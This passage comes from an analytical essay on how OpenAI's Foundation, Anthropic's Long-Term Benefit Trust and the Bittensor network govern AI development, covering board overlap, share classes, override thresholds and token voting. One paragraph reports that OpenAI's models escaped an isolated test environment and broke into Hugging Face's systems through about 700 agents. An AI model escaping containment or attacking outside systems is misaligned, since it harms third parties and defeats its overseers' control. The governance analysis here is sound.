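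It is harder to tell whether the committee must approve each release or only has the chance to object. California's agreement gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company and in a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final decision on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. Requiring the committee's approval is a much stronger check than letting it object, because busy part-time directors can let a deadline for objecting pass.

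The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has criticised OpenAI throughout, called this encouraging and counted the company as compliant on this condition. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he did so under oath. His testimony leaves open how long the delays lasted, what caused them, and whether they harmed the company. A company has little reason to resist a delay of a few days, so the lack of pushback may mean only that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would do the company much harm.

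A power over releases also does little about dangers that arise before a release. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and other accounts. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models' agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its tests of hacking ability on 7 July. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

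The committee could have intervened, since it oversees the development of models as well as their release. But it would have had to know about the earlier escapes, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. After the incident, the company gave the committee oversight of its investigation.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Preparedness Framework, which staff may consult before a release, had not been updated since April 2025, so it did not reflect the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, which is the Foundation's strongest safety power. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

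### Who sits on the two boards

When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board: Sam Altman, the company's chief executive; Bret Taylor; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. The eighth director, Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

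Two more people joined both boards in July 2026: David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement stressed their experience of running global institutions and their philanthropic work. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI also profiles both men's companies as customers on its website. Even if a bank's spending on AI software is small for both sides, it gives a director who runs that bank some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's management.

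According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano was appointed to its board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, but has only a non-voting observer's seat at OpenAI Group. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluations of models.

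In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that AI laboratories should stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". Few directors of any company's controlling body would say this about its main line of work, so it is good evidence that he is independent, though he has just one vote on the board.

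Adding these three to the list OpenAI published after the recapitalisation gives eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The share on both boards has fallen from 88% to 82%.

Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before a deadline. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year of the recapitalisation, and Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's wording is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to the directors of October 2025, one of those seven had to leave OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano's appointment does not satisfy the condition. OpenAI seemed to read it that way at first, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would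 "transition" to serving only there. If "current" refers to directors at the deadline, Christiano's appointment is enough. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people who sit on both boards, which adding a newcomer does not do.

### Does the Foundation supervise itself?

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days, and Kolter has since testified to two formal delays. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), therefore went too far in calling the Foundation's control "illusory" on the grounds that he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

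A more convincing criticism concerns the votes needed to remove a director of OpenAI Group. If removal takes a simple majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, or six votes, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four people who also sit on the company's board. Those four would probably have taken part in the decision at issue. A director who had voted for a risky launch at OpenAI Group would have to conclude, as a director of the Foundation, that the launch justified replacing the people who approved it.

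The safety committee has a milder form of the same problem. Only Kolter and Christiano are not on the company's board, so any other committee member must sit on both boards.

Giving control rights to directors who are loyal to the company can make it less accountable. Not For Private Gain argues that in that case OpenAI's Class N shares would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights can also keep out a mission-minded investor who thinks the board has become careless.

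The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI Group's growth. It owns a 26% stake and holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee in favour of speed. The effect is probably small for any single release, because 15 years is a long time and a disaster would also hurt the share price. But the Foundation receives nothing from the warrant if caution only keeps the company at its present value.

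Taylor's description of the Foundation may be more worrying than any of these incentives. According to Not For Private Gain, when he was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research, and the Foundation doesn't need to run a laboratory. But Taylor chairs the body that can halt a release, and he didn't mention that role.

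OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors know the company well, and a separate board might learn of a dangerous model only after its release. Hansmann and Thomsen's findings from Denmark support more distance between the boards. Those findings concern profits, but an outsider's view of the company seems at least as useful for judging safety.

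Defenders of the outcome can also reply that the Foundation kept far more power than OpenAI first offered it. Not For Private Gain's comparison of three versions of the structure supports that reply.

| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management | None | Appoints and can remove directors, and approves safety and security decisions |
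| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's direct control | None | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |

The campaign judged the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings to ask about them.

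The comparison with December 2024 is fair but limited, because OpenAI chose that starting point itself, and almost any later concession would look large beside a plan that gave the nonprofit no control. Compared with its position under OpenAI's structure of the previous six years, the Foundation lost direct management of the business and its claim to govern AGI, but kept a veto over safety and the power to choose the directors. Those two powers could be enough to protect the mission if the people who hold them are willing to use them against the company.

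Someone designing a similar structure could keep OpenAI's Class N shares and safety committee but also require a majority of the foundation's directors to hold no seat on the company's board. At OpenAI, four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to leave the company's board and serve only on the Foundation's. They could still follow the business by attending the company's board meetings as observers, as Kolter and Christiano already do.

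## Control by an independent trust: Anthropic

Anthropic's controlling body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors. None of the current trustees sits on the company's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors sit on the board they appoint. But the trustees have less direct power than the Foundation, which can stop the release of a model. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held a majority of the votes on most matters outside the trust's control. They may also be able to help override the trust.

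### The design of 2023

In 2021, soon after it was founded, Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A funding documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to test the legal design for weaknesses and look for suitable people. At the close of its Series C round, the company amended its charter to create the Class T shares and gave them all to the trust. Investors in that round and later ones got the right to elect one director.

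The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, as any public benefit corporation (PBC) must. They are therefore not instructed to put safety ahead of everything else, even if they think a model is unsafe, whereas OpenAI Group's directors are instructed to do so on safety and security issues.

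*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, explains that because the trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, the company can do so, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. They can probably act against trustees who break the trust's rules, but not tell the trustees whom to elect.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, because the designers wanted trustees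 to reassess one another often. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but just as easy for a majority to drop one who disagrees with them.

The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as when it needs to protect confidential customer information or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position, because its own board settles any dispute over how much support is reasonable.

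The trust was to elect one of the board's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. It would have a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best when few people have a say, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an experimental design.

### How slowly the seats filled

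In 2023 the news site Vox reported that the trust would elect its first director that autumn. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) criticised Anthropic for not disclosing whether this had happened, or even who was on the board and the trust. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026 after about two years, so he must have joined in the spring of 2024.

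According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, more than a year before the deadline. In April it filled the last of its seats by electing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Kreps left on 22 May, so the trust's directors were a majority for just over five weeks.

His seat was still vacant on 7 October, when a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), described the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board then had six members. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan held the trust's seats, while Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held seats that shareholders filled. Loops inferred by elimination that Liddell held a trust seat, because Anthropic had announced his appointment without stating who chose him. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break tied votes unless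 he had a conflict of interest.

A board vote split along those lines would have gone in management's favour, even though the trust was entitled to a majority. There is no public sign that such a split happened. But the trust could have removed the possibility by filling the seat, which it left empty for more than four months.

The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees at the time of the listing documents, with the fifth seat empty. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard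 physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. Christiano was the only technical alignment researcher among the first trustees, and none of the current four has made a career in AI. Trustees can choose directors without knowing how to train a model, but they need some way to tell whether those directors are asking management the right questions about a dangerous model. For that, they probably depend on advisers or on the company itself.

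### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026). The prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, sets out five classes of stock, three of which carry control rights but no economic rights. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

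| Class | Who holds it | Control rights | Economic rights | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Does not convert into another class |
| Anthropic Class N | Mainly strategic investors, plus the company's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
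| Class T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with an extra check on one seat | None | No expiry date |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None | Employees lose it if they join a rival |

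*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the powers of the trust and the founders together, or comparing their percentages, because the powers apply to different votes. The trust's share does not count in the general vote, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in the election of the trust's four directors. Between them, the trust and the founders can normally choose the whole board.

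Ordinary shareholders can rarely change a result, because the founders win the general vote whenever they agree among themselves, even if every other Class A holder opposes them. The founders do not need large stakes to do this. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, and Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. New share issues cannot dilute Class F's 50.1% of the vote.

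Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which may explain why investors accept the arrangement. But his figures cover only returns, so they don't show that founders' votes protect a mission.

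The founders must cast their Class F votes as a group, as decided by a majority of those still at the company, or four while all seven remain. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, which gives ordinary shareholders power that they normally lack. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, Class F also divides 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the general vote.

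### What the trust can and cannot do

Like the trust in the earlier worked example, the LTBT can replace its four directors but cannot order the company to hold back a product. Under Anthropic's registration statement, Class T carries no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The statement also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. The trustees can still advise the company.

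Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. This is probably true only indirectly. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust could then try to stop the step through its directors. An earlier version of the charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice of a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. The trustees could speak to every director in that time, and might even replace some, but they could hardly study a complicated sale.

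As a further check, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can put the trust's choice for one of its four seats to a vote of the employees. Employees have some claim to a say because they see more of the company than part-time trustees do, and many joined because of its mission. But they may also own a lot of stock, which would give them the financial interest in fast growth that the trustees are supposed to lack. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees forfeit their voting stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' staff out of the vote, but it also excludes people who left for a rival because they had lost confidence in Anthropic's safety work.

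The employees can reject the trust's candidate for only one of the seven seats, but the trust needs all four of its seats for a majority. If they rejected the candidate and the seat stayed empty, the trust would have three directors and the founders could have three. The board was divided this way throughout the summer of 2026. If the chief executive still has the casting vote he had before the listing, a delay in filling the seat would be enough to favour management.

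The membership of the nominating committee therefore matters. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement that this committee be independent. A Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, found that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei. The trustees must also give this committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee. The trust's control of the board thus allows an executive whom its directors are supposed to supervise to take part in challenging one of them. A designer could keep the employee vote but let only independent directors call it.

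Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. As of October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. This separates the committee from management more clearly than if a founder sat on it. But both men are company directors with duties to shareholders as well as to the mission, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation.

### The argument that the trust may be powerless

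Stein-Perlman's doubts concerned the shareholder override that Anthropic built into the trust. The company had not disclosed how large a supermajority the override required, and profit-minded investors might reach it easily if Amazon and Google held a large part of the votes. Investors might even get their way without voting, because trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers have a reason to avoid anything investors would dislike.

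Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as a sign that the terms might look bad. The trust agreement determines who has power over whom, and he could think of few ways publishing a percentage would hurt Anthropic unless the percentage looked bad. One reader suggested instead that the terms might give the trust strong powers, and that Anthropic might not want to alarm investors who had just watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive. Both guesses fit the facts available at the time. Stein-Perlman did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to intervene if it collapsed or abused its position.

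In 2023 the designers had already defended the override as a protection for shareholders in case the experiment failed. The supermajority required to use it would grow as the trust gained power and the company gained experience. Anthropic expected most changes to be made without the override, by agreement between the trustees and the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, between the trustees and the directors. Ending the directors' role at that point is sensible, because the trustees could otherwise have appointed most of the board and then agreed the terms of their own power with the people they had appointed.

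There is a good case for being able to remove the guardians of a company's mission. A Fortune article on OpenAI compares it with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand that Unilever bought and whose independent board kept control over its social mission. Several US states sold a total of almost $1 billion in Unilever holdings. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, called it ill-considered and told Fortune (2026) that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has even more to lose from bad trustees.

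But an override can be used against good trustees who are inconvenient as well as against bad ones. If trustees held up a profitable model for sound reasons, an investor who doubted those reasons would see them as much like the guardians that Fried described. The answer therefore depends on how many people must agree to an override, and on who they are.

Some readers who replied to Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the word "powerless". One would use it only if investors could stop the trust trivially, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought people should assign at least a 10% probability to the trust being powerless. The two seem to have meant different things by the word, which could also describe a trust that has a legal right to elect directors but can't use it when it matters most.

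Later documents resolve part of the criticism. The charter that loops examined had no clause allowing other shareholders to override the trust. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Amazon and Google, the two investors Stein-Perlman named, hold Class N shares, which have no general vote, so they could not use those shares to pass an override.

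### The override threshold

Earlier reports put the override threshold at 85% of the general vote. If that figure still applies and the founders' Class F votes count towards it, nobody can override the trust without the founders, because the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1%, so they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

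The founders' own Class A shares would supply some of those. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, which makes roughly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so the company has around 17 billion shares and the founders own about a tenth of them. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and neither their shares nor the fund's carry general votes. Class A is therefore at most about two-thirds of the company, and the founders have at least 15% of the Class A votes, or about 7.5 points. They would need only 27.5 of the 42.5 points that other people hold, or about 65%.

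According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which would reduce that figure a little further. Low turnout could raise it if the threshold refers to all votes in existence, because shareholders who don't vote would then count against the override. If a fifth of the other votes were missing, the founders would need about 81% of those that remained. If the threshold refers only to votes cast, abstentions wouldn't raise the figure.

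If the founders were deadlocked, an override would no longer need a decision by them as a group. Class F would follow the split among Class A holders, so 85% support in Class A would produce 85% of the general vote. That level of support would be hard to reach if even half of the founders voted their own shares against the override.

The 85% figure is uncertain because the listing may have changed the rule. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He may mean that employees' ordinary shares could bring the founders up to the threshold, or that employees' Class E shares carry a separate vote on changes to the trust. The second reading would fit Popular AI's description of Class E as voting on "specified protections". It would be more worrying if it meant executives and their staff could change the trust without any outside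 shareholder's support.

Anthropic filed its agreements with the trust and the founders as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its registration statement, so these terms no longer have to be guessed. Anyone who relies on the trust can look there for the percentage and the two terms needed to interpret it: which classes of stock count towards it and how uncast votes are treated.

### Do the founders protect the trust or weaken it?

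Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can refuse when commercial interests conflict with the mission. The founders present themselves as part of the answer. According to the Reuters report, the filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity.

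The founders' share does protect the trust against outside investors. An investor group that wanted faster releases could not override the trustees on its own, however much Class A stock it bought. The founders could also block a financing deal that required the trust to give up its powers, if the deal needed a general shareholder vote. The trust in the worked example has no such protection, and an investor there can win all three ordinary seats.

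But a trust is meant to check a company's leaders as well as its investors. All seven founders work at Anthropic, in posts that include chief executive, president, chief compute officer and chief science officer. Suppose the trustees decided that the company was releasing models too quickly and replaced two directors who had allowed it. The founders might sincerely believe that the trustees were wrong. Many outside shareholders would have a financial reason to side with the founders, who might then be able to win 65% of those shareholders' votes.

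Class F makes it easier for the founders to override the trust. Without it, an 85% threshold would apply to Class A votes alone. The founders, with 15% of those votes, would then need about 82% of everyone else's, compared with about 65% now. Their 15% would also be enough, or nearly enough, to block an override by investors. So for now Class F adds little to the trust's protection against investors and noticeably weakens its protection against the founders.

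This will change as the founders keep their pledges. After giving away 80% of their equity, they might hold only 3% of the Class A votes, too few to stop the other shareholders from reaching 85%. Proxies like Dario Amodei's could slow that decline. Once the founders' votes fall that low, Class F would become the trust's main defence against investors. The founders therefore have a reasonable argument for a special share whose power doesn't depend on how much equity they hold, but that argument supports only a right to block an override, not counting their 50.1% in favour of one.

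A designer could separate those two powers. The charter could require any override to have both the founders' consent and 85% of the other shareholders' votes. Investors still could not abolish the trust without the founders, and the founders would need broad support from people who do not work for them. Alternatively, the charter could keep the current vote but impose a delay of several months and require the company to publish the trustees' objections. That would protect the trust less but be more acceptable to investors who worry about trustees they cannot remove.

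These arrangements matter only if the trustees sometimes disagree with the founders. They could easily always agree, since the company chose the first trustees and management must be consulted about new ones. The founders might also protect the mission better than the trustees, because they know the technology. Trustees with little experience of AI could favour growth or misjudge a danger. The founders' three directors could then argue for caution, but they would need the support of one of the trust's four directors to prevail.

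### When the founders leave

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, Class A shares would carry the whole general vote. If the override threshold were still 85%, outside shareholders could reach it without the founders for the first time. The number of outside shareholders with votes could also grow, because Anthropic's Class N shares generally gain votes when sold to unaffiliated buyers.

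Anthropic has planned some protection for that period. According to the Reuters report, its board would be divided into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the shareholder-elected directors at a single annual meeting. Most large US companies have moved to electing every director each year, because staggered terms also protect directors who are doing a poor job.

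The filing also covers what happens if Class T disappears or passes to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protects the mission much less than an independent trust does, because the new holder could choose most of the directors and a PBC's balancing duty leaves directors wide discretion.

Once the founders' share is gone, the trust, if it survives, will have more influence over the board than any other group. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. Trustees choose their successors, so the appointments the current trustees make, including to the empty fifth seat, will shape the company long after the founders' votes have lapsed.

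## Spreading decisions among token holders and contributors

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are small groups, so anyone who wants to influence them knows whom to approach. Decentralised AI networks try to remove that weakness by having no controlling board. In Bittensor, the largest of them, token holders decide which AI work earns money, but one foundation still sets the rules through three keys it holds. Research groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience have shared decisions among contributors without issuing tokens, although they depended on whoever lent them computers.

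### The case for having no board

Supporters of decentralisation argue that a board or investor cannot capture a system that no single party controls. An investor can make its money conditional on a trust giving up its powers, and a government can pressure a chief executive. Neither can easily put such pressure on thousands of participants who live in many countries and need not give their names. Lui and Sun (2025) recount in *Bittensor Protocol* that Bittensor's founding paper compares the network to Bitcoin, with a token that resists censorship, a ledger that anyone can audit and workers who can stay anonymous.

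Many people share the worry behind this argument. BlockEden.xyz (2026) cites a study in which 48% of Americans thought that advanced AI was being developed mainly by and for a select few companies and governments, with too little public oversight. But a token network gives people a say only if they can afford tokens, and richer buyers get a bigger say.

Such networks can train large AI models. Covenant AI, a laboratory that built on Bittensor, used it to train a language model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called this the largest decentralised training run of its kind in history. But he left the network in April 2026 and wrote that its central promise, that "no single entity controls it", was a lie, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Bittensor's rules support his claim for some decisions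 but not for others.

### How Bittensor decides who gets paid

Bittensor pays people in its token, TAO, for supplying AI services. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) put the total value of TAO at $3.4 billion in March 2026 and counted 128 active subnets. A subnet is a separate market for one task, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold, with room for up to 256 participants. Its owner defines the task, miners do the work, and validators score it. TAO holders can receive a share of a validator's earnings without scoring work themselves by staking, or committing, their tokens behind that validator.

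Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes how the software uses validators' scores to set miners' pay, giving more weight to validators with more stake. For each miner, the software finds the highest score supported by validators who together hold at least half the stake, and lowers any score above it to that level. It then multiplies each validator's score by that validator's stake and adds up the results. Each miner's share of the pay equals its share of the combined total for all miners.

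Suppose a subnet's validators have a total stake of 100 units. Four validators have 30, 15, 10 and 5 units, and forty have 1 each. Every validator divides a score of 1 between two miners, X and Y. The three largest, with 55 units, give X 0.8 and Y 0.2, and all the others do the reverse. The highest score that at least half the stake supports is 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y, so the software cuts the other validators' 0.8 for Y to 0.2. X's total is 55 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.2 = 53, and Y's is 100 × 0.2 = 20. X receives 73% of the miners' pay. If the validator with 10 units switches to the other validators' scores, X receives 27%.

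The cut prevents a minority from overpaying its friends, but it also increases the influence of a narrow majority. Weighting the scores by stake without the cut would have given X 53%.

Validators also earn more when their scores agree with those of the validators who hold most of the stake. That discourages lazy or corrupt scoring, but it can discourage a validator from acting on a concern that others ignore. If one validator marks down a capable model for giving dangerous advice, and the validators with most of the stake do not, the model loses little and the lone validator will probably earn less. Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* adds that validators' judgment matters more where nobody can measure the quality of the work objectively. Safety is often hard to measure objectively.

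A subnet's owner also has considerable power. Miners and validators each used to receive 41% of the subnet's rewards, and the owner 18%. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, owners have set the split since October 2026. They can take up to 33%, must leave miners at least 33%, and can change the figures once a week. Under an August 2026 rule, a rival can take over a subnet without the owner's consent if one of the rival's keys reaches an 18% threshold of "conviction", a measure based on locked-up tokens.

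A separate rule sets how much each subnet gets, and Bittensor has changed it repeatedly. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators set each subnet's share. The share then depended on the market price of the subnet's own token, from November 2025 on the flow of TAO into and out of the subnet, and from July 2026 on price again, with a minimum level of demand. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that the flow rule rewarded subnets for propping up their own tokens, so several of the largest spent all or most of their revenue on buying them back. In April 2026, more than half of the subnets were destroying at least 99% of the rewards meant for miners, which reduced selling. A market vote of this kind serves a mission only if a subnet's token price rises when the subnet does good work.

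### Who can change the rules

TAO holders have no vote on any of these rules. Bittensor's *Governance* states that changes to the protocol, the shared software that every participant follows, go through the Triumvirate, three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation. Two of the three must sign each change. The foundation created Bittensor and appointed the key holders, whom Bittensor's roadmap describes as trusted developers acting as stewards for the community.

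NewReleases' *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v448*, a notice from August 2026, describes the upgrade procedure. An automated system submits half of the required approval, and the upgrade takes effect once the Triumvirate supplies the other half. Anyone can rebuild the program from the published code and compare the two versions byte for byte, so outsiders can see exactly what is about to change but cannot stop it. It is harder to find out who writes the code because RaoFoundation, the account that publishes it, lists no public members.

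In April 2026 the foundation handed nine collections of code, including the main tools for connecting to Bittensor, to a new organisation called Latent 11. The foundation presented this as decentralisation, but BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that the handover concentrated control of the network's only client software in a single organisation. The Triumvirate kept its power to approve upgrades after the handover, as the August notice confirms.

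Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes a system in which only approved computers can add blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger, so holding TAO does not entitle anyone to run the ledger either. Computers with more than two-thirds of the voting weight must agree before a block becomes final, and privileged administrators can change the list of approved computers. An investor who bought 60% of all TAO would have great influence over rewards but no vote on the protocol and no place on that list. This arrangement protects Bittensor from a hostile buyer by leaving the power with the foundation.

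Token holders had more formal power two years ago. A December 2024 edition of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a Senate of leading validators, more than half of whom had to approve each Triumvirate proposal. Bittensor has since removed the Senate from its software without first putting a replacement into use.

The planned replacement would let about 20 appointed people make proposals. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers, 16 with the largest stakes and 16 leading subnet owners, would then have between one and two days to object. The change would take effect automatically unless at least 51% of them voted against it.

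Under such a rule, every reviewer who fails to vote helps the Triumvirate. With all 32 seats filled, stopping a proposal would take 17 objections. If only ten reviewers noticed it in time and all ten objected, it would still pass.

Low turnout is a familiar problem in token voting. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange whose token holders vote on its rules, created 1 billion tokens in 2020 and let a proposal pass with as few as 40 million in favour, or 4% of the total. A higher threshold might have left it unable to decide anything. Bittensor currently holds no such votes, so it has no turnout to measure.

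The plan would also now make Triumvirate members harder to remove. Bittensor's February 2026 roadmap would have let the large stakeholders and the subnet owners each replace one member every six months. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, as updated in August, replacing a member goes through the same process as any other privileged decision, which starts with the Triumvirate's own approval. Two members could therefore block every attempt to replace them.

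Other changes favoured the community. When TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* described an earlier draft, the foundation controlled most of the accounts that could make proposals. By June the plan was to appoint community members as proposers, according to Taostats' *Governance*. But proposers can only suggest changes, so letting the reviewers choose at least one Triumvirate member would help the community more. The designers could also keep automatic approval for urgent repairs and require a majority in favour for everything else. Bittensor's list of upgrades, which runs past October 2026, does not include the new system.

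### Measuring concentration

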